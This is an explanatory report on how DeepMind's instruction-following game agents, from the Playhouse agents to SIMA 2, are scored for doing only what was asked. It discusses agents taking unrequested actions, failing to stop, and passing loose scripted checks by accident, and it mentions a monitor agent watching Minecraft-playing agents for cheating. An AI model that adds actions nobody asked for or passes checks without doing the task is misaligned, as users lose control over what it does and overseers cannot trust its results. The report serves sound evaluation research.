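# Instruction adherence in language-directed 3D game agents: how SIMA and its predecessors are tested on doing only what was asked

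## What it means for a game agent to do only what it was told

A language-directed game agent is an AI system that controls a character in a 3D game or simulated world. It receives the screen image and an instruction in everyday language, such as "go to the spaceship", and outputs movements, key presses and mouse clicks. Between 2020 and 2022, Google DeepMind built several such agents that act in a simulated house, the Playhouse. It followed them with SIMA in 2024, which plays commercial video games, and SIMA 2 in 2025. None of these agents plays for a high score, a point Google DeepMind (2024) made when it announced SIMA. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), SIMA's technical report, distinguishes following instructions from maximising a win rate and from merely playing plausibly.

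Other game agents get much broader instructions. In October 2026, four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind model, defeated the dragon that is Minecraft's final boss after 27 hours. According to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026), these agents play by writing short JavaScript programs, without seeing the screen or using a keyboard. The programs move the character through a code library, Mineflayer, and the agents read the outcome of each program before writing the next. Their only instruction was to beat the dragon, and the win counted despite 605 deaths along the way. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* mentions a fifth agent that watched the session for cheating. An instruction that broad permits almost any action, whereas "mine oxygen" permits very few, so an agent that brings back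 the oxygen may still have done many things nobody asked for.

### Three generations of agent

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the first Playhouse agents, which DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built in the Playroom, an early version of the Playhouse. The agent steers a simulated robot around randomly furnished rooms full of toys and household objects. It sees a colour image of only 96 by 72 pixels and reads text. Fifteen times a second, it chooses where to look, which way to move and whether to grab or drop something. It can also produce words from a vocabulary of about 550. Typical requests are to lift a toy, bring an object or answer a question about the room. People took 28 seconds on average to carry out such requests.

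A year later, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced MIA, the Multimodal Interactive Agent. MIA works in a house of several adjoining rooms, sees the same small image, and can rotate, push and pull objects as well as grab them. The human sessions used to train it lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each, at roughly 39 seconds per instruction.

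SIMA, short for Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent, operates in more than ten environments, rather than just the simulated house of the earlier Playhouse agents. Some are research worlds, and others are commercial games such as No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, and Valheim, a survival game set in a Norse world. SIMA receives the same screen images as a human player and outputs keyboard-and-mouse actions, eight at a time. Its tasks are much shorter than those of the Playhouse agents. Abi Raad and colleagues concentrated on instructions that take less than about 10 seconds, partly because the general problem is hard and partly because a user can string short tasks together in new settings.

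SIMA 2 replaces most of this machinery with a language model. The SIMA Team's report *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a lighter model in Google's Gemini family, that takes in 720p video frames and writes structured text, which software converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys. The text can also include internal reasoning and conversation with the user. Task length varies widely. Some tests allow as little as three seconds, while in one demonstration the agent must climb to the second floor, turn left into a particular room and fetch a headset from the end of the hall. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (November 2025), presented the change as a move from instruction-follower to "interactive gaming companion". An agent that works out intermediate steps for itself also has more opportunity to add steps the user did not want.

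### Learning by copying people

All these agents learn mainly by behavioural cloning. People play while software records what they see and which actions they take; training then adjusts a neural network until it predicts the human's action from the images and text that came before. For the Playhouse agents the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

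Here *B* is the number of recordings in a batch, *o* is everything the player had observed up to step *t*, *a* is the action the player took, and π is the probability that the network assigns to that action. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1.

No term in this sum measures whether anyone carried out the instruction. The network learns what people tend to do after hearing certain words, including any fidgeting. The sum also weights every step equally. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), a DeepMind paper on testing the Playhouse agents, points out that doing nothing for a moment counts as much as a grasp, although the grasp may be the one action that determines whether the task succeeds. A network can therefore predict people's actions well overall and still pick up the wrong object.

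Errors also compound, because one wrong move takes the agent into a situation that no human recording covers, where its next move is more likely to be wrong too. With an error rate of ε per step, the loss of performance over *T* steps can grow in proportion to ε*T*², so tripling the length of a task can multiply the loss by nine. The 2020 agents addressed this with adversarial imitation, in which a second network learned to tell human play from agent play, and the agent earned reward for play that passed as human. MIA replaced this with more data and a simpler extra training objective, judging whether an image and a piece of text belong to the same recording. SIMA adds a different objective, predicting whether the goal is complete. SIMA 2 follows its cloning stage with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and earns reward when a checking function confirms success. Some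 tasks also give rewards for controllability.

What the agent learns to imitate depends on how its training data paired instructions with actions. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* introduced a method of collecting this data from two people, a setter and a solver. The setter receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looks around the room and types an instruction of their own. The solver carries it out. DeepMind collected 610,608 such sessions of up to two minutes, with 320,144 different setter utterances. The SIMA team used the same method but had both people share a single view, to match its recordings of one person playing alone.

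For those solo recordings, someone plays freely and an annotator labels the recording afterwards. In SIMA 2's version, the players describe their own actions. *SIMA 2* acknowledges that a label written in hindsight has no causal tie to what the player intended at the time, whereas a setter's instruction always precedes the solver's actions. This matters especially when the player does something extra. Suppose a player glances at a menu on the way to mining oxygen, and the whole recording is later labelled "mine oxygen". An agent trained on it would learn that the glance is part of the task. Live instructions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because solvers also do extra things out of habit.

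Stopping after finishing a task is a separate difficulty, because people playing freely usually go straight on to the next thing. The SIMA 2 team added time steps with no action to a small set of curated examples so that the agent would learn to stay still when it was done.

### Completion, adherence and five kinds of deviation

An episode is one attempt at one instruction from a fixed starting state. Completion means that the requested result occurs at some point in the episode, whatever else the agent does. Instruction adherence means that the agent does what the instruction asks, on the right target, without actions that the instruction neither asks for nor requires. Strict success, which lies between the two, is completion that also satisfies a stated rule against extra actions. How close it comes to adherence depends on the rule.

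Agents can depart from an instruction in five ways:

- Wrong target. The agent does the right sort of thing to the wrong object. Given the instruction "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow", one Playhouse agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion.
- Irrelevant action before the task. The agent does something unconnected first and then turns to the instruction. People do this as well: an experienced No Man's Sky player, asked to "recharge the mining beam", began by opening the menu of the starship.
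- Extra action during the task. The agent starts on the right thing, interrupts it for something else, and returns.
- Failure to stop. The agent completes the task and carries on acting without a new instruction.
- No attempt. The agent stands still, wanders, or does something with no bearing on the request.

The last kind belongs on the list because an agent that never moves would get full marks on a measure that counted only extra actions. An agent that looks for oxygen and finds none is different, because it has attempted the task and failed to complete it.

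Some failures fit more than one category on the list. Another No Man's Sky player, asked to "mine oxygen", scanned the surroundings and then entered analysis mode. Abi Raad and colleagues give this as a likely reason why the player failed the test. It could count as irrelevant action before the task or extra action during it, depending on whether scanning counts as starting the task. An instruction can also fit more than one object. In one Playroom session, a setter who was looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table. The researchers counted the session as a success, which was reasonable because the words fitted both objects. Adherence means following the instruction the agent received, whatever the setter privately intended.

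### Extra steps and implied steps

Few instructions list every action they require. Abi Raad and colleagues note that crafting an item often means opening a menu. An agent that opens the crafting menu after being told to "craft a stone axe" is therefore still doing only what it was told. The same is true of an agent that equips a tool before mining, because it cannot mine without one.

A workable test is whether the agent needed the step to bring about the result from its starting state. If the tool is already in the character's hand, putting it away and taking it out again is an extra action, although the same key press would have been necessary a moment earlier. The test should also account for what the agent could see. If the agent looks left for oxygen that is actually on the right, the movement is wasted only in hindsight, and a fair judge would treat it as searching. Opening a menu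 during a mining task may or may not be an extra action, depending on whether the menu holds the tool.

To judge whether an agent did only what it was told, a scorer has to know what the game requires for the task. Counting actions is not enough, because an agent that follows the instruction slowly may press more keys than a quick one that takes a detour.

### Four agents and three scoring rules

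In this invented example, four agents receive the instruction "mine oxygen" in the same starting state, already holding the right tool. Each of the three scoring rules applies separately and requires the agent to mine some oxygen.

| Agent | What it does | Any completion counts | Irrelevant first actions fail | Continued action after completion fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mines oxygen and stops | Success | Success | Success |
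| B | Opens an unrelated menu, then mines oxygen and stops | Success | Failure | Success |
| C | Mines oxygen, then goes on to mine carbon | Success | Success | Failure |
| D | Mines only carbon | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Success rate | | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The agents' behavior is the same in every column, but the success rate falls from 75 to 50 percent when the rule changes. The two rules that produce 50 percent give the same result only for A and D, because one rejects B and the other rejects C. Enforcing both rules leaves only A, for a success rate of 25 percent.

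DeepMind's own tests have used rules of all three types. In the 2022 Playhouse evaluation, raters placed one marker on each recording, at the first success or the first failure, so C's carbon would come after the marker and not affect the result. SIMA's human judges were told to fail agents like B. Some of SIMA 2's automatic tests limit how much an agent may do after completing the task, so C could fail them. Percentages from these tests are not interchangeable, even when they share a name.

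A strict success rate alone also doesn't show why episodes failed. B and D both fail under the rule against irrelevant first actions, yet B delivered the oxygen and D never touched it. Readers can separate these cases only if a paper reports both the completion rate and the strict success rate for the same episodes. With 75 percent completion and 25 percent strict success under both rules, two thirds of the completed episodes contained something extra (1 − 25/75).

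### Why commercial games are hard to score

In a research environment, the experimenters own the simulator and can read every object's location from it. Commercial games generally do not expose this information, so an outside scorer has to work from the screen image and the agent's key presses. Some games print a message when the player collects a resource, which helps the scorer check completion, but games are much less likely to print a message confirming that the player did nothing else. Completion can be checked by detecting one event, whereas checking adherence requires ruling out everything else the agent might have done, including actions that leave no trace on the screen.

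The games also do not provide a reward for every instruction a user might type. They record their own quests and pickups, but SIMA's designers had in mind other requests that may match no recorded goal. Abi Raad and colleagues give the examples of piling up rocks as a marker and trying to jump across a chasm. Access to a game's internal state would not be enough to judge such requests. Even in the Playhouse, where researchers had that access, a scripted test for "lift" had to specify exactly how high an object must rise. The 2021 team judged it infeasible to write reward functions for open-ended requests, where success is often ambiguous or subjective. An adherence rule would also have to specify which other actions each request permits.

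Tests in commercial games are also hard to repeat. Each copy of a game needs its own graphics processor, tasks load slowly, and it is difficult to restore exactly the same situation twice. This makes it harder to tell whether an agent behaves a certain way habitually or did so by chance in one episode.

Finally, the games keep running while the agent computes its next move. Julian Togelius, a game AI researcher at New York University, calls real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. SIMA issues actions in groups of eight, and both the images and the key presses take time to cross a network. Its designers compensate for the lag but cannot eliminate it. If a key press lands just after the oxygen arrives, the agent may have chosen it before the screen showed any oxygen, so a judge watching the recording cannot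 be sure whether the agent failed to stop.

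## Human judgement of agents in the Playhouse

The Playhouse has no score or win screen, and users can ask for anything they can put into words, so DeepMind had people judge its agents there. To save the judges' time, it used automatic measures to choose which agents they would evaluate. From 2020 to 2022, the team changed who judged, what the judges watched and how they scored it. These choices limit what readers can learn from the published success rates about actions the user didn't ask for.

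### Raters and setters as judges

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, contractors from Google's internal labelling platform judged the agents in two ways. For the first, the researchers rebuilt the room from a session between two people that had been kept out of training, then replayed the setter's movements and typed instruction while an agent took the solver's place. A rater watched the recording, skipping back and forth, decided whether the agent had succeeded and, if so, marked the moment it first did. The researchers collected roughly 10,000 rated episodes per agent. They left out requests to hand something to the setter or to do two things in a row, because a replayed setter cannot react to the solver.

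For the second, a person played the setter live, typing an instruction, watching the agent, and pressing a key once the agent had finished or had clearly failed. Separate raters later judged 27,895 recordings across four agents.

Under both methods, an episode passed if the rater marked success at any point in it, which this report calls completion. Raters judged spoken answers more strictly. They saw at most five seconds of recording after the agent's first words, and only the first answer counted. An agent that answered "red" and then corrected itself to "blue" failed, whereas an agent that picked up a red toy before fetching the blue one could still pass.

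The best agent succeeded in 57 percent of the replayed episodes and 59 percent of the live ones. People in the solver's role succeeded in over 90 percent. The researchers suggest that live setters may have helped the agent slightly by staying out of its way. Individual raters agreed with the majority about 88 percent of the time on the best agent's episodes. Some disagreement came from vague words such as "near", and some from inattention.

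The people who gave instructions to MIA, the 2021 agent, also judged it, reporting after each interaction whether it had done what they asked. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes them as non-adversarial, meaning that they didn't search for failures or try to coax the agent into bad behaviour. MIA succeeded over 70 percent of the time. This was 75 percent of the human rate, which implies that people succeeded 93 percent of the time or slightly more. The paper's abstract gives 75 percent as MIA's own success rate, but the results section makes clear that the figure is relative to the human rate.

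A setter and an outside rater can judge the same behaviour differently, because the setter knows which object they had in mind and the rater has to infer it from the words. The setter also has to deal with any mess the agent makes, because they give several instructions in a five-minute session. The 2021 paper gives no rule on extra actions, so each setter decided for themselves whether a detour mattered.

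The house, the sessions and the judges all changed, so the rise from 59 to over 70 percent is not a clean measure of progress. In a fairer comparison, the team trained MIA on the 2020 data, and it beat the earlier behavioural cloning agent by 20 percent on average on a set of automatic tests.

### Scripted probe tasks

These automatic tests, which DeepMind called scripted probe tasks, are an early form of ground-truth evaluation. A script issues a fixed instruction and reads the result from the simulator. Three of the six tasks ask questions, about colour, existence and number. The other three ask for actions:

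- Go: the agent must come within one metre of a named object or landmark in 30 seconds.
- Lift: the agent must raise a named object above one metre. If it picks up anything else first, the episode ends with a score of zero.
- Position: an object of one named type must come within one metre of an object of another named type. The script ignores everything else the agent does.

The 2020 team typically ran each agent through 1,000 episodes per task. The table lists the action scores next to the raters' judgements of recorded episodes, which cover questions as well as actions.

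| Solver | Raters' verdict | Go | Lift | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | over 90% | 84% | 93% | 65% |
| Best agent | 57% | 69% | 79% | 37% |
| Same, without replayed human setters in training | 47% | 64% | 76% | 32% |
| Cloning plus extra training objectives | 37% | 47% | 55% | 19% |
| Cloning alone | 20% | 35% | 13% | 14% |
| Cloning alone, no language input | under 5% | 19% | 4% | 12% |
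| Cloning alone, no vision | 2% | 17% | 0% | 2% |

Lift is the only one of these action tasks with a rule against an extra action. The agent must not pick up any other object, but it may knock over or push them, so the task measures strict success only in a narrow sense. The episode also ends as soon as the agent lifts the right object, so the script doesn't test whether the agent then stops.

Under a loose success rule, an agent can pass without following the instruction. The agent without language input could not know what the script had asked for, yet it ended up close enough to the target in 19 percent of Go episodes. It scored 12 percent on Position, almost as much as the same kind of agent with language, so many of that agent's successes may have been accidents. It scored only 4 percent on Lift, probably in part because the episode ends at the first wrong pick-up, although the tasks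 differ in other ways too. On Position, when both objects are movable, an agent told to put a ball near a box also passes if it carries the box to the ball.

The best agent succeeded on Lift 79 percent of the time. The other 21 percent includes attempts where it grabbed the wrong thing and attempts where it grabbed nothing, but the published scores do not separate the two.

Another 2020 experiment shows why a test should check which object the agent moved. The researchers trained agents on 40,498 episodes in which people put a requested object on a bed, and a script checked which object arrived there. The plain cloning agent had learned to fetch things and put them on the bed, but it seemed to pick them at random. If the script had checked only that something reached the bed, this agent would have looked competent. The researchers also removed every orange duck from the training data, about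 23,000 episodes, and then asked agents to lift an orange duck in a room that also held ducks of other colours. These agents did almost as well as agents trained on all the data. SIMA's later tasks with distractor objects also test whether agents choose the wrong object.

Scripts were unreliable even at recognising when a task was complete. In the 2021 tests, MIA could name a colour correctly and still fail because the script's list of accepted answers lacked "cyan" or "sky blue". When the researchers corrected the counting script, scores changed by up to 30 percent. People also fell short on these tasks, partly because their idea of a finished task did not always match the script's criteria.

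### Why predicting human actions is a weak test

The easiest measure to compute is the log-probability that the network assigns to each action a person took in recordings held out from training. The agent does not have to act in the environment. Behavioural cloning optimises the same quantity, so researchers can track it throughout training with little extra work.

An invented example shows how average loss can mislead. Suppose a recording has 100 steps, of which 99 are routine and one is a choice of which object to grasp. Network A gives the human's action a probability of 0.90 at every step, including the grasp. Network B gives it 0.93 at the routine steps but only 0.05 at the grasp. B has the lower average loss, 0.102 against 0.105, so it looks like the better imitator, but it would choose the right object only one time in twenty. Real recordings are similarly lopsided. In MIA's training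 data, idle time averaged 69 percent.

The same thing happened with real agents. In 2020, the two agents that also trained on adversarial rewards predicted human actions worse than the agents trained by cloning alone, but did better on the probe tasks and with the raters. In 2021, the team tried stopping training when MIA's loss on unseen recordings was lowest, a standard precaution against overfitting. The resulting agents did worse on probe tasks and in human evaluation "without exception".

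The measure also cannot detect an extra action, because the agent never takes an action of its own. It even gives a better score to a network that predicts people's detours.

### The Standardised Test Suite

By 2022 DeepMind wanted an evaluation method that was closer to live human judgement than scripted tests were, but faster than live sessions. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the Interactive Agents Team introduced the Standardised Test Suite, which puts every agent into the same recorded situations. It works in five steps.

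1. Researchers choose the scenarios. They went through a month of sessions between two people, none of it used for training, and picked ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes/no questions. They aimed for a range of difficulty within each category and judged it by intuition.
2. The simulator replays the context. Up to a chosen takeover point, the agent sees what the human solver saw and has to repeat the human's actions. The takeover point might be the moment the setter says "take the ball from the shelf", or the moment the solver approaches the shelf.
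3. The agent continues alone for a fixed time. The setter stands still, since their recorded movements would no longer fit. Each agent gets ten attempts at each of the 160 scenarios, 1,600 in all.
4. Annotators watch the recordings and place one marker on each, at the first success or the first failure.
5. The share of successes becomes the agent's score, which the researchers can break down by category.

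Step 2 affects how many chances an agent has to go wrong. An agent that takes over when the instruction arrives can wander into the wrong room or pick up something unrelated on the way, whereas one that takes over at the shelf starts after the human has already made most of those choices. Two suites with identical instructions could therefore show different amounts of stray behaviour just because their replays ended at different points.

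Step 3 removes the setter's reactions. A live setter might say "no, the other one" when the agent reaches for the wrong ball, but a frozen setter cannot correct the agent or answer if it asks which ball to take. The Suite also cannot test requests such as handing an object over.

The annotators were fairly reliable judges, reaching close to 90 percent balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) on reference recordings with known answers. When playing the scenarios themselves, annotators succeeded in about 73 percent on average, although experts came close to 100. To explain the failures, the researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as unsuccessful. They traced 59 to the players, including 25 in which the player made no attempt and 13 that ran out of time. The other 41 came from the marking: 11 plain mistakes, 15 ambiguous cases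 and 15 cases of what the team called rigidity. If that sample is typical, marking accounts for about 11 of the 27 percentage points between the average annotator's score and 100 percent.

### How closely the measures tracked live judgement

The 2022 team compared the measures by ranking a set of agents with each one and checking how well that ranking matched the one from live judgement. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

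| Measure | Correlation with live judgement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.46 | Automatic during training |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 | Automatic once written, but slow to write and in constant need of refinement |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | Under a sixth of the human hours that live judgement takes |
| Live judgement | | About 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent |

Judging each agent live takes about 183 hours of play, at five minutes an episode. With the Suite, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25 percent fewer annotators. The team used it to evaluate over 500 agents, including one that could not be tested live because it was too large to run in real time.

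All three action tasks in the 2020 table ranked the agents in the same order as the raters did, despite the middling figure for probe tasks. But those agents were very far apart, from 2 to 57 percent, whereas the 2022 comparison included many closely related versions of MIA. The team found that probe tasks lose their value once agents pass a certain level of competence. Log-probabilities have a similar problem, because the scores of good agents bunch together near the limit.

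The size of the Suite's lead over the probe tasks is less certain than it looks. The published significance levels for the first two correlations fit a sample of only about 19 agents. For a sample that size, the usual approximation gives a correlation range of roughly 0.55 to 0.93 for the Suite and 0.25 to 0.85 for the probe tasks. There are other good arguments for the Suite, including that people judge the actual behaviour.

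Live judgement is also an imperfect standard. People choose their own instructions, and the team noticed that they gave somewhat easier ones to less competent agents, which makes weak agents look better than they are. The Suite avoids this by fixing the instructions, but a fixed set can become too easy, and the team soon had agents that matched the average annotator on it. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the follow-up that used human feedback to train a reward model, describes the original scenarios as lacking "challenging instructions".

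These correlations have a more basic limit as evidence about adherence, because they compare the order of agents and not the verdicts on individual episodes. All the agents learned from recordings of people in the same simulated house. If they all picked up the same habit of handling nearby toys before starting a task, a test that deducted points for the habit and one that didn't could rank them identically. A correlation of 0.81 is good evidence that the Suite can separate better agents from worse ones, but it is no evidence that either the Suite or live judgement detects extra actions.

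### Whether an agent could move other objects and still pass

Suppose a setter says "lift the ball". One agent lifts a lamp, puts it down and then lifts the ball. Another lifts the ball first and then the lamp. The published rules treat the two agents as follows.

| Test | Lamp first, then ball | Ball first, then lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 raters | Pass, because success counts at any point | Pass |
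| 2020 Lift probe | Fail | Pass, because the episode ends with the ball |
| 2021 setters | No published rule | No published rule |
| 2022 Suite | Depends on whether the annotator considers the lamp a failure | Pass, because the marker goes on the first success |

The Suite's entry for the first agent depends on how annotators interpret one phrase. The 2022 team told them to mark a failure "if the agent fails before it succeeds", but the paper does not define failing. One annotator could reasonably count lifting the lamp as a failed attempt at the instruction. Another could consider it harmless, since nobody had asked the agent to leave the lamp alone, and wait to see what the agent did with the ball. None of the three papers states whether human judges should fail an agent for moving other objects.

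The evidence is mixed on whether annotators were meant to penalise actions that the instruction didn't call for. The 2022 team calls both the choice of candle and the choice of cushion wrong in the case of the agent that touched a yellow candle to a cushion. That suggests that picking up the wrong object counted against an agent, but this agent never completed the task, so it would have failed anyway. The review of the 100 failed human attempts points the other way. Some annotators had failed solvers for typing in the chat unnecessarily, and the team listed this as an annotator error, in the same rigidity category as complaints about potted plants lying on their sides. A test of adherence should count an unnecessary message as an extra action, but the team evidently wanted annotators to judge whether the task got done.

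This makes the Playhouse success rates hard to convert into adherence rates. The 2020 figures of 57 and 59 percent are completion rates, and it is unknown how many of those episodes also contained extra actions. The Suite's scores fall between completion and strict success, depending on how each annotator understood failure. Agents in the Suite kept acting until their time ran out, so the videos show whether they stopped after finishing, but annotators marked the first success, so the scores leave out what happened afterwards.

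Completion time comes closest to a measure of detours. Annotators marked when each success occurred, so the 2022 team could compare how quickly agents finished. Many of its better agents were also faster, and the team suggested that faster agents might be more goal-directed, less clumsy or better at finding their way. Completion time alone can't separate these explanations, because an agent that handles three toys before the right one takes longer, and so does one that walks straight to the target and fumbles the grasp. Someone has to watch the agent to tell which happened.

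### What could carry over to SIMA

SIMA's tests kept several methods from the Playhouse. People again watched recordings and marked whether the agent had succeeded, while scripts checked the simulator's state in the research worlds. Earlier work had already shown that log-probabilities were a poor substitute for watching an agent act. Arun Ahuja, a technical lead on the 2021 and 2022 Playhouse papers, was also an author of SIMA's technical report.

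The Suite's replay method was less suited to commercial games because it depends on returning to the exact state in the recording. Even in its own world, the 2022 team needed considerable engineering to do that. SIMA's designers did fill the gap in the Playhouse instructions, with their rule against irrelevant first actions.

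## Expert judges of recorded play in commercial games

SIMA's human judges watch a video of the agent attempting one instruction in a commercial game and mark the attempt as a success or a failure. Abi Raad and colleagues used judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours, often over several weeks. They typically had five judges rate each video, and they told judges to fail any episode in which the agent performed irrelevant actions first, even if it then completed the task.

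Under this rule, SIMA's human-judged scores are strict success rates, whereas the 2020 Playhouse scores were completion rates. But the published rule covers only the start of an episode. It doesn't specify how to judge an agent that stops halfway to do something else, or one that keeps acting after finishing the task.

Abi Raad and colleagues do not define "irrelevant", so the judges had to rely on their own experience of the game. That experience can also lead them to miss unnecessary actions. For example, a judge who always scans the landscape before mining might not notice that the agent didn't need to.

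The researchers used human judgement where they had no automatic sign of success. They call it their most general method, but also their slowest and most expensive. In commercial games, each of three separately trained versions of SIMA attempted each task once, so at five ratings per video, 100 human-judged tasks would take about 1,500 ratings. Using five judges helps correct for a careless one, but it gives little evidence of how the agent usually behaves, because all five watch the same attempt.

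### Tasks built from verbs and saved games

The researchers wrote the instructions for all the games from one list of verbs, which combined common English verbs with others that came up in gameplay and while people were trying out the agents. The instructions range from simple ones such as "turn left" to ones that require specialised knowledge, such as "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing". To follow "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", the agent has to identify a character by what they are doing.

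Each instruction also starts from a saved game. The team collected save files from expert play and wrote scripts that install the game, start it, click through the main menu and load the right file. Unlike the replays in the Playhouse's Standardised Test Suite, a save file doesn't show the agent any of the play that came before, so the agent may need to look around or check which tool it is holding while judges are watching for irrelevant actions.

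A task is one save file paired with one instruction, so a single save can serve several tasks. Abi Raad and colleagues recommend reusing saves this way because an agent can guess the goal if the scene suggests only one sensible thing to do. A scene with plenty to do also helps test adherence, because it gives the agent more chances to do the wrong thing.

The whole set contains 1,485 tasks across seven environments, three of them research worlds and four commercial games. The tasks fall into nine skill categories, which include movement, navigation, resource gathering and object management. MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark that the researchers cite for scale, has 1,581 tasks in four categories. Human judges scored only some of SIMA's tasks. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), the announcement of SIMA, describes the evaluation as "in part using human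 judges", but neither it nor the technical report gives the share. The announcement also gives a count of 600 basic skills, which is lower than the number of tasks, presumably because the same skill recurs in different saves and games.

SIMA's scores in individual commercial games combine human verdicts with automatic checks for on-screen messages. A judge should fail an agent that opens an unrelated menu before collecting wood, but a check for the "wood collected" message would pass it. When a game's score mixes both methods, readers cannot treat it as a completion rate or a strict success rate, or convert it into either.

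The skill categories have a similar limitation. Most tasks require several skills, but the researchers assigned each task to the one category that represented it best. If an agent told to make an axe gets lost in a menu or picks flowers first, the failure counts against crafting in both cases.

### People and agents in No Man's Sky

To find out how people would score under the same judging, Abi Raad and colleagues created an additional set of tasks in No Man's Sky. The tasks tested a focused set of skills in diverse settings, and ranged from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The human players had experience with the game and had taken part in the project's data collection. The same judges rated people and agents with the same setup, and the researchers did not tell the judges that some recordings showed people.

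| Player | Success rate | Share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60% | 100% |
| SIMA | 34% | 57% |
| Agent trained and tested without language | 11% | 18% |

An agent can score 11 percent on these tasks by habit alone. For example, one that walks forward most of the time will often pass "walk forward". SIMA scored 23 percentage points above this baseline, a little under half the human experts' margin of 49 points.

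Not telling the judges whether a person or an agent was playing reduces the risk that they would be more forgiving towards people. This works only if the judges could not guess from the recording, and people and agents may well move the camera differently. The published account mentions no check on whether the judges could guess.

Abi Raad and colleagues write that some of the human failures "appear to be" due to unnecessary behaviour before the task. In their examples, one player opened the starship menu before recharging the mining beam, and another entered analysis mode before mining oxygen. The researchers don't say how common this behaviour was.

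Such detours may also lower SIMA's own score. These players took part in collecting SIMA's training data, so the recordings probably contain the same habits, and the judges would fail SIMA for reproducing them.

The success rates alone do not show how much of the gap between people and SIMA comes from extra actions. If judges made no mistakes, the two invented cases below would both produce the published rates of 60 and 34 percent.

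| | Experts complete | SIMA completes | Difference in completion | Difference in strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 26 points |
| Case 2 | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 26 points |

In case 1, a third of the experts' completed episodes began with irrelevant actions, compared with 15 percent of SIMA's. SIMA would keep to the instructions more closely than the experts and would mainly need to become more capable. In case 2, SIMA is almost as capable as the experts, but 43 percent of its completed episodes began with irrelevant actions, compared with 8 percent of theirs. A developer would respond quite differently to the two cases.

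### How much rater disagreement could explain

Abi Raad and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect player might not score 100 percent on these tasks, because judges disagree about the more ambiguous ones. "Walk forward", for example, does not specify how far. The researchers publish no agreement rate and do not explain how they combined five ratings into one result.

The way ratings are combined can greatly change the score. Suppose a player carries out every instruction flawlessly. Each judge, deciding independently, has a 90 percent chance of passing the episode on a clear task and a 60 percent chance on an ambiguous one. A fifth of the tasks are ambiguous. The table shows the score this player would get.

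| How the ratings are combined | Clear tasks | Ambiguous tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five ratings | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Majority of the five | 99% | 68% | 93% |
| All five judges must agree on success | 59% | 8% | 49% |

Under the third method, the perfect player would score lower than the experts did. Abi Raad and colleagues collected several ratings to make the assessments reliable, and that purpose fits an average or a majority much better than the third method. With either of those, disagreement accounts for 7 to 16 percentage points of the experts' 40 percent failure rate in this example. Unfinished tasks and the rule on irrelevant actions would have to account for the rest.

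Real judges are not fully independent, because they received the same instructions and may share habits from playing the same game. If most of them think scanning before mining is normal, adding more judges will not correct for that. When an instruction has two reasonable readings, more ratings only give a better estimate of how many judges favour each one.

### Whether the rule is too strict

Experienced players fail 40 percent of the time, so the test may be penalising harmless behaviour. Opening the wrong menu may take only a second or two and change nothing in the game. Under SIMA's rule, a player who does this and then recharges the mining beam gets the same mark as one who never works out how to recharge it.

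Some of the penalised actions may be preparation for the instructed task. The player who opened the starship menu could have been looking, mistakenly, for a way to recharge the beam. Scanning before mining oxygen may be how a player finds the oxygen. A recording shows judges which menu the player opened but not why, so a mistaken attempt to follow the instruction can look the same as a distraction.

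DeepMind researchers had previously favoured more lenient judging. When Playhouse annotators failed people for typing unnecessary chat messages, the 2022 team considered the annotators too rigid. The SIMA team asked its judges for something close to that strictness.

Tim Harley, one of the project's leaders, said that SIMA "isn't trained to win, it's trained to do what it's told", according to Ars Technica's *Google’s new gaming AI aims past “superhuman opponent” and at “obedient partner”* (2024). The main argument for this strictness is that users build longer activities by giving SIMA one short instruction after another, so detours can add up. A two-minute job might consist of twelve ten-second instructions. If the agent starts each one without a detour 90 percent of the time, and the detours are independent, it starts all twelve without a detour only 28 percent of the time. A detour can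 also disrupt the next instruction, because "turn left" leads somewhere else if the agent has wandered off.

Abi Raad and colleagues do not give this reason for the rule, but *SIMA 2* gives it for a related one. In some automatic tests, the agent may take only a limited number of actions after completing a task, which *SIMA 2* says helps to show whether users can readily chain tasks together. In a chain, anything the agent does after finishing one instruction also comes before the next. The argument therefore supports limits at both ends of an episode, though the published rule for SIMA's judges covers only the beginning.

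Strict judging also helps rule out accidental success, which may have inflated some of the Playhouse probe scores. An agent gains less from luck if judges fail it for gathering three other things before the requested one. Even with this rule, the agent without language passed 11 percent of the No Man's Sky episodes, and it would probably have passed more without the rule.

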